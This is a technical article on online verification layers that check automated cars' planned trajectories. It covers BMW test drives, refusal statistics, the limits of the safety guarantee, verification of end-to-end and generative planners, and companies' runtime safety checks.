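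The fallback works only if the controller never waits for the check to finish. It must already have the complete fail-safe trajectory and switch to it at the planned time unless a newly verified plan has arrived. A simple clock can trigger this switch, so it happens even if the checking program is slow, stuck or has crashed. If a layer instead checks each command separately and stores no fallback plan, a late result means the car must either execute an unchecked command or compute a safe one at the last moment.

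## How does the check perform in traffic, and what does its guarantee leave out?

Researchers at TUM and BMW have tested online verification with a safety layer installed in a BMW 7 Series. In August 2018, Pek and Althoff carried out 127 test drives on a fenced track near Munich, and the car stayed safe in all of them.

The track was much easier than real traffic. The car drove no faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h), with no other traffic around it. Its sensors had to detect foam dummies of a car and a pedestrian, but the researchers simulated the moving road users by adding them to the car's list of detected objects. The weather ranged from heavy rain to sunshine.

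### An erratic planner on an empty track

Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad planner to show that the layer works with any proposal. It chose target speeds and sideways movements at random. The car could physically drive the planned trajectories, but the planner ignored obstacles.

In one drive, this planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s toward a foam dummy car in its lane. The layer let it continue for 7 seconds, until the last moment the car could still stop, then braked to a standstill directly in front of the dummy. In another drive, which Pek describes, the car was traveling at 13 m/s. At that speed, the car could still swerve after it was too late to brake to a stop, so the layer waited, steered into the left lane and stopped there.

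In other drives, a simulated car cut in from the left lane and braked hard. The ego vehicle braked when it could use only the two left lanes, and swerved onto the shoulder when it could use that too. In the pedestrian tests, a foam dummy stood at the edge of the lane, and the researchers simulated it stepping out at 1.5 m/s. They timed this so that the car would have to swerve, which it did at about 12 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s². Pek describes such maneuvers as close to the physical limits, although tires on a dry road allow about twice that acceleration.

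These drives show that a real car can carry out the emergency motions and that the layer starts them in time. They provide little evidence about how other drivers behave. The check assumed that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 m/s², which is gentler than a real emergency stop, and the researchers chose how the simulated vehicles behaved.

### Checking a human driver

Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17 km route between two BMW sites in and near Munich to find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic. A human drove the route in afternoon commuter traffic in March 2019, with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. The layer had no control over the car. The researchers ran it on the recordings afterward and treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as a proposal to continue the same way for six seconds.

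The researchers analyzed the drive with the most refusals, which lasted 21 minutes. Of 6,157 checks, 6,056 (98.36%) passed and 101 failed. They examined every refusal by hand.

| Cause of the refusal | Number | Justified, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | yes |
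| Right of way missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | no |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

By this count, 54 of the 101 refusals (53%) were unjustified. Another 18 resulted from uncertain measurements, where refusing was correct given what the car knew, but better sensors might have shown that the road was clear. If these count as unnecessary too, the share rises to 71%.

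The right-of-way refusals occurred because the prediction included other vehicles turning in front of the ego vehicle when they should have waited. The map refusals all came from one incident, in which the vehicle ahead pulled into a parking area that was not on the map. The program could no longer determine which lanes that vehicle could use, so it predicted that the vehicle could go anywhere, and the predicted area soon overlapped the ego vehicle's position.

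That incident also caused the longest unjustified intervention. The fail-safe trajectory would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds before a new proposal passed the check. Passengers would probably feel this average deceleration of 2.7 m/s², and the driver behind would have to react to it, although Pek and Althoff write that passengers would not immediately recognize such a situation.

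The 101 refusals cover only about 21 seconds of the drive. This is encouraging, but the route was favorable because the driver had the right of way on most of its roads and traffic lights controlled the intersections. An experienced human also makes better proposals than an erratic planner. The layer never took control, so the recordings cannot show how the rest of the drive would have gone if the car had braked at each refusal.

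### Three dangerous moments in Munich

The 2020 study by Pek and colleagues tested the layer over many planning cycles in critical city traffic. Pek's dissertation describes three such scenes, recorded in the Munich area and replayed in simulation: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian who walks into the road while looking at his phone. The researchers chose these situations because most urban accidents happen in similar ones. Each scene lasted about ten seconds, and the car replanned every 0.6 seconds.

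In the left turn, the car had to let a cyclist pass before it could cross in front of the oncoming cars. The layer rejected the turn from 2.4 to 5.4 seconds into the scene because it could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car until the cyclist had definitely passed. The fail-safe trajectory had to end before or beyond the intersection so that the car would never stop in the middle. Once the cyclist had gone, the layer accepted the proposed turn and the car completed it.

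During the lane change, the car always had a fail-safe trajectory ready but never had to use one. At first, the vehicle approaching in the left lane could have accelerated and closed the gap, so the fail-safe trajectory led back into the right lane. The gap was still large enough 0.6 seconds later, and the car completed the lane change.

The researchers ran the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners. Two of them avoided the most likely motion of other traffic. The third ignored other road users, yet the car still executed only verified motions. In the left turn, this planner sped toward the intersection, so the layer had to brake at up to 6 m/s², but the car then waited for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the layer had to intervene repeatedly, but the car averaged 6.4 m/s, slightly more than the 6.1 m/s it averaged with one of the planners that accounted for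 the pedestrian.

The evidence that the layer can handle arbitrary trajectories comes from the three planners, which people wrote by hand. Pek also tested a learned planner, but it chose from only three highway actions. It had no collisions in ten 500-second simulations with the layer on, and crashed in nine of the ten with the layer off.

Five academics at British universities commented on the study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* (2020). The roboticist Noel Sharkey thought the research was heading in the right direction but said its authors oversold its usefulness, because they had tested it only in simulation. The track tests only partly answer this criticism, because they involved no real traffic. Other comments concerned the assumptions behind the guarantee, each of which can fail.

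### Road users that the sensors miss

The proof covers only the objects on the car's list. John McDermid, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, pointed out that a car may mistake two vehicles for one, or misclassify what it sees, as an Uber test car did before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Misclassification matters because the prediction uses different limits for each type of road user. If the program classifies a cyclist starting from rest as a pedestrian, it reserves a radius of 2 meters instead of 7 meters for where the cyclist could be after two seconds.

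McDermid also expected the planner and the checker to share sensors, because a second set costs money. In that case, the same error that makes the planner propose a dangerous trajectory also makes the checker accept it. Giving the checker its own sensors and detection software would make this less likely.

Even a detected object has an uncertain position and speed. The program enlarges each road user's starting area to allow for measurement errors, so Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist, was only partly right to object that the system appears to ignore how confident the car is in what it sees. But Pek sets the size of these errors to one standard deviation, as reported by the tracking software, and normally distributed errors would exceed that about 32% of the time. Althoff and Dolan's bounds for position, by comparison, covered 99.7% of readings.

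Bounds three times as wide would bring the coverage to the same level but cause more refusals. Koschi and Althoff mention set-based observers, which can strictly bound measurement errors. Neither remedy addresses uncertainty about whether an object exists.

### Road users that nobody can see

Even if every sensor works perfectly, the car's list of detected road users does not include a child hidden behind a parked van. Koschi and Althoff therefore add phantoms to the list, which are imaginary road users placed wherever a real one could be about to come into view.

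The program first determines the field of view, the area in which the ego vehicle is certain to detect everyone. It finds each place where a lane, bicycle path or sidewalk crosses the edge of this area, and works out whether someone entering there could get in the ego vehicle's way. If so, it puts a phantom road user there. A phantom car may have any speed up to the model's maximum, and a phantom pedestrian may walk in any direction. In the ego vehicle's lane, the program places a stationary phantom at the edge of the field of view, so that the vehicle always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The program then predicts the phantoms' movements as it does those of real road users.

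At a simulated intersection with a sensor range of 33 meters, this produced three phantom cars, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. Such phantoms can delay the ego vehicle considerably. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and cars are assumed to exceed it by up to 20%, a phantom car 20 meters from the intersection could arrive in 1.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle may have to creep forward until it can see farther down the side street.

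Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction live in a BMW during the four drives on the 17 km route. Over 29,818 planning steps, it processed 163,715 detected road users and obstacles and 211,863 phantoms, counted again at each step. The program ran reliably, but the test treated the field of view as a plain rectangle and ignored the areas within it hidden by trucks or buildings, which are the hardest part of the problem. The method also covers only the entry points on the map, so somebody has to add any door that pedestrians can come out of.

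### People who break the rules

The same drives show how often the assumptions about other people fail. The program drops a rule for anyone who breaks it and raises a numerical limit for anyone who exceeds it.

| Assumption | Road users | How often it failed | Highest limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration up to 8 m/s² | motor vehicles | 0.03% | 15.1 m/s² |
| Speed up to 1.2 times the legal limit | motor vehicles | 0.2% | 3.4 times the limit |
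| No driving backward | motor vehicles | 2.0% | not applicable |
| Acceleration up to 1 m/s² | pedestrians | 6.9% | 7.4 m/s² |
| Speed up to 2 m/s | pedestrians | 5.8% | 6.8 m/s |
| Staying on the mapped road | cyclists | 31.1% | not applicable |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these failures to measurement errors or gaps in the map. The 15.1 m/s² acceleration supports this, because ordinary tires cannot produce it. But they acknowledge that some road users did break the rules. Pedestrians also sometimes run. When the program corrected the speed limit for a pedestrian, the new value averaged 3.4 m/s. A person running at that speed gets 2.8 meters farther in two seconds than the original limit allows.

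Correcting the model after a violation may be too late. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 16 meters to stop. If a pedestrian steps out illegally 10 meters ahead, the program detects the violation when the car can no longer stop in time. The stored fail-safe trajectory doesn't help, since it was computed on the assumption that the pedestrian would stay on the sidewalk.

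In the scene with the phone, the car slowed down in time to avoid the man because the researchers had switched off the rule against crossing before he stepped into the road. The test therefore shows that the layer protects a jaywalker whom somebody has already identified. Pek suggested that a separate program could decide when to switch off a rule by predicting who is about to break it. Chrisley asked how the program would know to do this when, for instance, children are around but there is no official school nearby. Sharkey doubted that the sensors could tell that someone is looking at a phone.

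Switching off the rule for everybody would avoid this problem, but the car would then have to be ready for each person on the sidewalk to walk in front of it. Koschi and Althoff propose that once a collision is inevitable, the car should switch to a mode that makes the collision less severe. This is sensible, but the guarantee does not cover it.

Obeying traffic rules can also keep the car from making the best response. Chrisley argued that a harmless infraction by the automated car could sometimes prevent a serious crash. In a mild example from the recorded human drive, a pedestrian stepped onto the road and the layer could not find a new way to stop within the lane, but the human driver passed him by moving slightly into the oncoming lane. Pek recommends letting automated cars use areas such as the shoulder in an emergency, which would require lawmakers to change the traffic rules.

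### A car that strays from its plan

The layer verifies a planned motion, but the car never follows a plan exactly. During the BMW test drives, it was up to 2.25 meters from its planned position. The car was 2.17 meters wide and the lanes 3.5 meters, leaving 0.67 meters on each side. A sideways error of 2.25 meters would therefore take the car well out of its lane, and the same error along the road could use up the gap to a stopped car.

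Althoff and Dolan's method calculates how far the car may deviate from its planned trajectory and includes these deviations in the check. Pek's fail-safe planner does not, and he acknowledges that a deviation could cause a collision in the worst case. The test drives were safe, but the proof did not fully cover the real car's motion.

The usual remedy is conformance testing, in which engineers record how the real car moves and compare the recordings with the mathematical model. If the car does something the model excludes, they allow for larger disturbances and sensor errors until the model covers every recording. This makes the model more credible but cannot prove it complete, because a later drive may involve ice, worn tires or a heavy load that the recordings did not include.

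In a follow-up project, a student supervised by Pek used the test-drive data to estimate these errors. She then built a library of 16,000 one-second pieces of motion, with the deviations computed in advance. A program replaced each fail-safe trajectory with a matching chain of pieces. The car's possible positions stayed clear of the obstacle in a braking maneuver but extended beyond the edge of the road in a swerve. The approach again requires a finite list of motions, although only for the emergency plan and not for the planner's proposals.

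### Turning traffic law into numbers

Leaving out a traffic rule makes the car more cautious, as the 33 right-of-way refusals show, but including a rule that forbids too much is more dangerous.

In the left-turn scene, for example, one of the oncoming cars could have turned right into the same street as the ego vehicle. The prediction excluded this because the car would then have been following too closely. This is a plausible reading of the law, but a driver making that turn may interpret the law differently. If the reading is wrong, the guarantee fails even when every driver obeys the law.

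Many of the numbers do not come from traffic law. Pek took the top speed for pedestrians from ISO 13855, a standard for protecting workers near factory machines. The same research group has used pedestrian accelerations of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s² in different experiments. In two seconds, a pedestrian starting from a standstill can cover 1.2 meters under the lowest value and 4 meters under the highest, if the limit on top speed is ignored. The choice of value can therefore determine whether a car is provably safe.

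Engineers can use recordings to find which limits people regularly exceed and then raise those limits, but recordings can't determine how unlikely a behavior must be before the car may ignore it. Pek wants authorities, manufacturers and mobility companies to agree on the specification. Pek and Althoff argue that their layer would then adapt automatically, since all the rules enter it through the predicted areas.

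### From mathematics to code

A proof about equations does not guarantee that a program implements them correctly. Computer scientist Harold Thimbleby's main criticism of the 2020 study was that it presented mathematics rather than an algorithm and did not discuss the large step from one to the other.

In 14 checks, the solver found no fail-safe trajectory although the situation was safe. Pek could not determine the cause but suspected the interface between two programming languages. These failures only made the layer reject safe motions, but the team had not verified its code, so another error could make the layer accept an unsafe one. Pek warns that a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data outside its assigned memory, could lead to incorrect results.

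He proposes writing the mathematical model in a formal language such as Isabelle or SPARK and using model checking to show that the program conforms to it. The sensors, computers and brakes would need to be equally dependable. The strictest automotive safety level, ASIL D, requires fewer than one failure per 100 million hours. The 127 test drives produced 12 hours of data, which is too little to establish such a rate.

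### Does the car become too cautious?

Heydecker, a professor of transport studies who also commented on the 2020 study, accepted that the layer keeps the car safe under its assumptions. But he expected low speeds and stop-and-go driving, because the car does not anticipate what other people will probably do. McDermid noted that in one of the study's examples the car was on a fail-safe trajectory more than half the time. He thought this would make it a nuisance to other road users and possibly a danger to them. Legal safety does not cover that danger, because a driver who runs into a car that has braked without need is still at fault.

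Pek and Althoff reply that a car seldom carries out much of a fail-safe trajectory, because a new proposal usually passes the check within moments. In TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), Althoff said that the simulations had shown no loss of performance. Pek makes the more cautious claim in his dissertation that the losses are negligible.

McDermid's observation and the refusal rate of 1.64% are compatible because they describe different kinds of driving. He observed a short scene that the researchers had chosen for its danger, whereas the refusal rate comes from an entire commute with a competent driver. A learned planner in a crowded city center would probably fall between the two. As traffic increases, the predicted areas cover more of the road, so fewer proposals can pass.

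A study of passengers' comfort gives some support to the researchers' view. Pek and his colleagues had 31 people drive through five dangerous highway scenarios in a simulator while a cruise control managed the speed. Adding the safety layer significantly improved the participants' feeling of safety in four scenarios and their comfort in three. However, the comparison was not fair, because the version with the layer received information about vehicles cutting in, while the ordinary version considered only one vehicle ahead. Some of the improvement may have come from this information rather than from the verification.

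### Relaxing the worst case

The most obvious improvement is to add right-of-way rules, which could have prevented up to a third of the 101 refusals. The car would then no longer wait for drivers who are supposed to wait for it. But it would be less protected against a driver who ignores a stop sign, because the program would detect the violation only once that driver had entered the intersection. RSS compromises by letting the car proceed only while the other driver can still stop.

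Pek also suggests modeling how drivers respond to one another, such as when someone slows down to let the ego vehicle merge. This would let the ego vehicle use gaps that the present check rules out. But a plan that depends on another driver yielding needs a fallback in case that driver changes their mind. Cars that exchange their plans by radio could rely on each other more, as Heydecker noted, but this does not help with pedestrians or older cars.

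The car could also use probabilities to free up space by ignoring motions that almost never happen. Koschi and Althoff object that most probabilistic methods give no guarantee, and they prefer a guarantee that depends on legal assumptions. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because their own limits also leave out rare behavior, such as a pedestrian who runs. However, Koschi and Althoff state openly which behavior the proof excludes.

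*High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lingguang Wang's 2024 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, extends RSS to more types of intersections and to hidden traffic. It relaxes the assumptions only when the car has information that justifies doing so. In one relaxation, the car tracks hidden stretches of road over time. If it has just seen that a stretch was empty and no vehicle could have reached it since, it does not need to assume that one is there. The assumptions about other drivers stay the same, but if the sensors missed a vehicle earlier, the car can later wrongly treat a hidden stretch as empty.

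Another relaxation applies when the car can see the vehicle in front of the one it is following. If the system then plans for milder braking by the followed vehicle because the road ahead is clear, the car is no longer protected against a driver who brakes hard for no visible reason.

Key components of Wang's system have run in experimental vehicles on a test track and on ordinary roads. This is useful evidence from outside the Munich group, but it does not replicate the BMW tests, because the system makes high-level decisions such as changing lanes or yielding, and a separate planner turns them into trajectories. The other road tests of verified trajectories are closely linked to Althoff, who developed the method that he and Dolan tried out at Carnegie Mellon, and whose university ran the later project with Ford. At the time of the BMW drives, the authorities had not yet approved letting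 the planner control the car on public roads, and Pek named letting it do so in city traffic as the next step.

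## Can the check be applied to today's end-to-end and generative planners?

The overlap test works on a trajectory from any source. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes trajectories as the dominant output of end-to-end planners in current research and notes that a program can check them for collisions and road edges more easily than raw steering commands. The safety layer in the BMW could therefore have checked proposals from a large network instead of a hand-written planner.

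The difficulty is the layer's other input, the list of nearby road users. In a modular car, perception produces this list for both the planner and the layer. Learned planners have often worked within such a system. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that engineers often let the learned planner choose only the maneuver and keep conventional planning below it as a safeguard. An end-to-end network, however, can turn camera images into a trajectory without producing the list.

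### Where the checker gets its picture of the road

Many end-to-end networks learn to detect objects because this helps them plan. The survey distinguishes detection tasks that engineers use only in training from outputs that remain available while the car drives, and only those outputs can help a safety layer.

If the layer relies on the network's own list of detected objects, it can catch planning errors but not perception errors. It will reject a trajectory that runs through a cyclist the network has detected, but it will accept the same trajectory if the network has missed her, because she won't be on the list.

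The verification layer therefore needs a separate description of the road. This must include the position, speed and type of each road user, with bounds on the measurement errors, and the area in which the sensors would have detected anyone present. It must also include the lanes, the traffic rules that apply there and the available grip. The planner must supply a series of positions with times, starting from the car's actual position. It must do so early enough for the check to finish, because a late verdict counts as a rejection.

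Generative planners are useful here because they can produce several trajectories for the same scene, such as one that passes a parked van and one that waits behind it. The verification layer can test them all against a single prediction of the traffic. However, extra samples do not help if they are all versions of the same unsafe overtaking maneuver.

### When a car cannot drive the proposal

A generative planner usually learns the shape of trajectories without learning the limits of tires and steering. If the planned positions are 0.1 seconds apart and one of them is off by 5 centimeters, following the points exactly would take an extra acceleration of 2 · 0.05/0.1² = 10 m/s², which would use all the grip of a dry road. A strict check would reject this trajectory even though a car could easily follow it closely.

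Wang and Althoff avoided the problem by having their network output control inputs, which a vehicle model turned into a trajectory. Another option is to have a controller follow the flawed trajectory as well as it can. The check must then cover the resulting motion instead of the proposed trajectory, because the two can differ by more than the gap to the next obstacle.

### Verifying the controller instead of the planner

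*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) develops the second option into a full method. Tools that prove properties of neural networks can handle controllers with a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters. Nath, Yin and Chou therefore left the planner unverified and trained a small network, with at most about 100 neurons, to follow its plans.

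At each step, the controller receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next N points of the plan. The robot then moves according to

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(p_{k+1} − x_k, …, p_{k+N} − x_k), w_k),

where x_k is its state at step k, p_{k+1} to p_{k+N} are the planned states, π is the controller, w_k is a disturbance of limited size, and f is a model of the robot's motion. The plan enters this equation as a fixed list of numbers, so the planner's parameters do not appear in it.

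A verification tool applies the equation over all 100 steps of a plan at once. It computes a box R_k for each step that contains every state the robot could be in, for all permitted starting states and disturbances. The plan passes if

R_k ⊆ S for every step k, and R_K ⊆ G,

where S contains the safe states, G contains the goal states and K is the last step. This is an over-approximation, so a pass is conclusive and a failure may not be.

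The controller's small size matters because the tool's boxes were looser for larger controllers, even though those controllers followed plans more accurately. For a neural planner with about 750 neurons, the boxes grew without limit although the real motions stayed close together.

The experiments used simulated quadcopters and wheeled robots, and one real wheeled robot. In one simulated flight past an obstacle, only seven of a million random trials ended in a collision, and a smaller set of trials would probably have missed them. The computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the plan failed the check.

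The controller alone made many plans safer. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a trajectory in many small steps, 78.5% were safe as generated and 94.4% were safe when the controller followed them. For 108 plans from a related method called flow matching, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, planned from an image and a written instruction, and only 16% of its 50 plans were safe even with the controller.

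After verification, all motions from the tested starting region were safe, because the method keeps only plans whose proof succeeds. This 100% safety rate does not measure how often the planner's own proposal would pass.

### A finite set again

The proofs are too slow to compute while a robot moves. For plans lasting 5 to 10 seconds, computing a proof took between 52 and 123 seconds for the wheeled robot and the simpler quadcopter model. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, the proof for a 5-second plan took 36 minutes.

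Nath and colleagues therefore check plans in advance. They sample plans from the generative planner, discard those that hit something, compute the boxes for the rest and store each plan that passes. When the robot is about to move, the planner proposes a new plan and the program executes the stored plan closest to it, which amounts to action projection onto a finite set.

Unlike the maneuver automaton of Heß and colleagues, the set comes from a learned planner, so no engineer has to decide that the robot should be able to go above an obstacle as well as below it. If the planner has learned both motions, the library can include both. Once the robot is moving, though, it is still limited to the motions in the library.

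How large must the library be? Suppose a share p of the planner's samples falls close enough to some safe plan. To store a close match with probability 1 − α, the method needs at most

ln(1/α)/p

samples, provided the robot's motion is free of random disturbances and the nearby plans can also be verified. For p = 5% and a probability of 95%, this is 60 samples. For a maneuver that the planner proposes only once in a thousand times, it is about 3,000. At two minutes per proof, one after another, 3,000 proofs would take four days, although a graphics processor can run several in parallel.

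The main reason to go beyond a fixed list of maneuvers is to allow unusual ones, which are also the most likely to be missing from this library. In the experiments, a few plans were enough to imitate the planner closely, but the task was only to fly around one stationary obstacle.

Traffic is harder because the obstacles move and every junction has a different shape. A car could compare stored boxes with the predicted areas of other road users, as Heß and colleagues proposed. In one of the quadcopter experiments, comparing a set of stored boxes with a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds, which is more than two cycles at 20 Hz. Nath and colleagues list faster computation as future work so that the method can handle changing surroundings.

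The method needs a library of stored plans only because its proofs are slow to compute. Althoff and Dolan used a conventional controller with known equations, and they computed during the drive how the car might deviate from its plan. An end-to-end network could propose a trajectory for such a controller to follow, and the safety layer could check everywhere the controller might take the car. The network could then propose plans that aren't in the library, and the check would also cover the tracking errors that Pek's fail-safe planner left out.

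### Checks without a proof

Most recent systems that check end-to-end planners do not attempt a proof. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a checking program to existing driving networks without retraining them. A separate detector describes the scene from camera and laser data, and a language model that can read images helps remove false detections. A rule-based program then scores each proposed trajectory on collisions, road edges, time-to-collision, lane keeping and progress. Only trajectories that score above a threshold and meet a few other conditions can reach the controller.

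If no proposal passes, the language model selects a recovery maneuver such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The program tries different parameters for that maneuver and reports why a candidate failed, so the language model can adjust the maneuver or pick another. The recovery maneuvers come from a fixed list that people designed, while proposals in normal driving aren't limited to a list.

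The parts were tested one at a time on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards, with an end-to-end network called SparseDriveV2 as the planner.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With check and improved scene description | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery maneuvers as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
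| Full system, exact scene data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check by itself prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it could often only slow down or stop after a rejection. Better information about the scene then reduced collisions further and increased route completion. This is direct evidence that the performance of an end-to-end planner's checker depends on the quality of the checker's perception.

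Recovery maneuvers got the car moving again but led to more collisions. Even with exact scene data, the car was involved in about one collision every nine routes. Perception errors cannot explain these collisions, though some may have been other drivers' fault. A score computed from an expected future can accept a trajectory that ends in such a collision, whereas set-based prediction would reject the trajectory if any legal behavior by another driver could lead to one. This stricter check would probably also have stopped the car more often.

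The gains were smaller with BridgeDrive, a better planner, where the share of successful routes rose from 85.0% to 90.3%. The detector was itself based on BridgeDrive, so the planner and checker were less independent in this case, but there was also less left to improve.

In a comparison on a subset of 160 routes, adding a braking rule based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to SparseDriveV2 lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%, while *AutoAgent0* reached 83.8%. A layer that can only brake has the same weakness as a verifier without a good way to correct proposals. However, the language model in the recovery process takes seconds to decide, so the car needs something safe to do in the meantime.

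A collision-free trajectory can also be wrong. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a required stop, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. Checks that considered only driving safety detected none of these faults. A monitor that also simulated the rest of the trip raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. The monitor took only 0.08 milliseconds per step, partly because it simulated a single future instead of every permitted one.

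The lack of proofs in these systems fits the survey's finding that public work on end-to-end driving offers mostly benchmark results. The survey recommends that researchers who add a safety layer report what triggers it, how often it intervenes and how much it reduces the vehicle's progress. According to the survey, including the layer in training can improve the planner but may make the layer harder to certify. A layer that acts only on the finished trajectory is easier to keep separate from the planner, but it doesn't improve later proposals.

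### A certified checker beside an uncertified planner

Engineers have long paired a capable but unproven controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. Tsai and Hariri trace this design to the Simplex architecture. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how a car with a learned planner could win approval with such a design. Eicher works for TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company that also supported the research.

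The proposal uses ASIL decomposition, a provision of ISO 26262 that lets engineers divide a safety requirement between separate parts of a system. A checker called the Supervisor meets ASIL D, the strictest level, and the planner need not meet any level. As with Pek and colleagues' safety layer, engineers could then change the planner, or let it keep learning on the road, without a new approval.

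The check works only if every trajectory goes through the Supervisor before reaching the controller. The Supervisor must also run separately from the planner, on equally dependable hardware, and be simple enough for engineers to verify. It checks both the proposed trajectory and a fail-safe one, and if either fails, the car follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

To find out what the Supervisor must check, Stahl and colleagues listed everything the car interacts with, such as the road, other road users and traffic signs, and asked what could go wrong in each case. They arrived at six requirements for trajectories.

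| Requirement | Who or what covers it |
|---|---|
| The car perceives all objects correctly | assumed; another system must ensure it |
| The car causes no collisions | obstacle check for stationary objects, RSS distances for moving ones |
| The trajectory starts where the car is | distance check; the measured position is assumed correct |
| The tires have enough grip | formula for combined braking and steering; the grip value is assumed correct |
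| The car can physically perform the motion | limits on turning radius, acceleration and braking |
| The car obeys the rules of the road or race | simple rules, such as a top speed |

A trajectory is unsafe if it violates any requirement that the Supervisor checks. Stahl and colleagues caution that their procedure cannot guarantee a complete list of requirements.

In tests on an autonomous race car's software, the Supervisor classified all 32 constructed scenarios correctly, although the criteria for dangerous traffic accepted either verdict over a fairly long period. It also raised no false alarms on recordings from the real car, whose planner kept comfortable distances. The researchers present it as an illustration of the method, not a finished product.

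vom Dorff, Böddeker and colleagues, in *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving*, pursue a similar goal with a lightweight design that aims to comply with ISO 26262 without duplicating too much of the car's equipment.

The Supervisor takes its data from the point between perception and planning, but an end-to-end planner does both in a single network and may have no such point. The car then needs a second perception system, and the item in the first row of the table becomes the hardest part of the approval. Stahl and colleagues relied on radio messages for correct data, which is more suitable for a race track than for a street with pedestrians.

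Modern object detectors are themselves neural networks, so certifying the second system could bring back the difficulty that the Supervisor was meant to avoid. A simpler detector that only detects whether a space is occupied might be easier to certify. But if it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a motorcycle, the layer has to allow for the movements of both, and more proposals will fail.

### What companies say about their own checks

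Several companies now describe a separate check on a learned planner's trajectories. Their public descriptions mention rules, certified software or AI, but not a formal proof for each trajectory.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the car's trajectories and a separate layer in the car that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is a "hard backstop" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also "AI-based", and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. If a learned component decides whether a trajectory passes, somebody would have to prove that component correct before the check could give a guarantee like Pek and Althoff's.

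It is also unclear how independent the check is of the planner. According to the 2025 description, the large model behind Waymo's planner also generates signals for validating trajectories. This sharing saves computation, but an error in the shared part could affect both the proposal and the check.

There is still a good reason to use AI in such a layer. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so an overlap test could accept a trajectory that passes close to the fire, while a model that understands images can suggest another route. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division in the research it reviews. Methods for handling physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, whereas researchers mostly rely on testing for situations that require understanding what a scene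 means or that differ from the training data.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that competitors take a risk by relying on single end-to-end systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but NVIDIA, which sells an end-to-end system, also pairs it with conventional software. In NVIDIA's launch announcement for its Halos safety system, Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on automated vehicles, said that end-to-end development rules out traditional methods of designing and verifying a system part by part.

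NVIDIA's driving software has two parallel parts. One runs Alpamayo, an end-to-end model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. The other is a conventional perception and planning system that NVIDIA says is safety-certified. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a human driver still supervises, NVIDIA says the conventional system provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Verification requires an account of the road separate from the planner's, and this system comes closer to providing one than a check based on the planner's own perception would.

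NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo but does not specify the method. Elsewhere, NVIDIA describes its guardrails for AI models as deterministic, rule-based functions that engineers designed to stay within defined bounds. Such functions are easier to analyze than a neural network, but a deterministic rule can still miss a dangerous trajectory.

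The newer Alpamayo 2 Super also outputs a written explanation with each trajectory, which NVIDIA uses in its safety validation. The explanation may help engineers find out why a maneuver went wrong, but it cannot replace a check of the trajectory because, according to the survey, it may not reflect how the network produced the motion.

General Motors takes a similar approach in *Compound AI*, where guardrails act directly on trajectories and enforce physical limits, drivable space and safety margins. The guardrails can use the same perception outputs as the planner, such as maps and the tracked positions of other vehicles. Sharing these outputs gives the guardrails the object list they need, but also exposes them to the planner's perception errors.

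Mobileye's check has the strongest formal basis of these because it uses RSS. Mobileye describes RSS as safety principles that its AI does not have to learn, and combines it with several types of sensors and overlapping algorithms. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that TÜV SÜD had certified the company's safety approach for Level 4, at which a car drives itself within a defined area without a human as backup. Such a certificate covers the approach and does not prove that each trajectory is safe.
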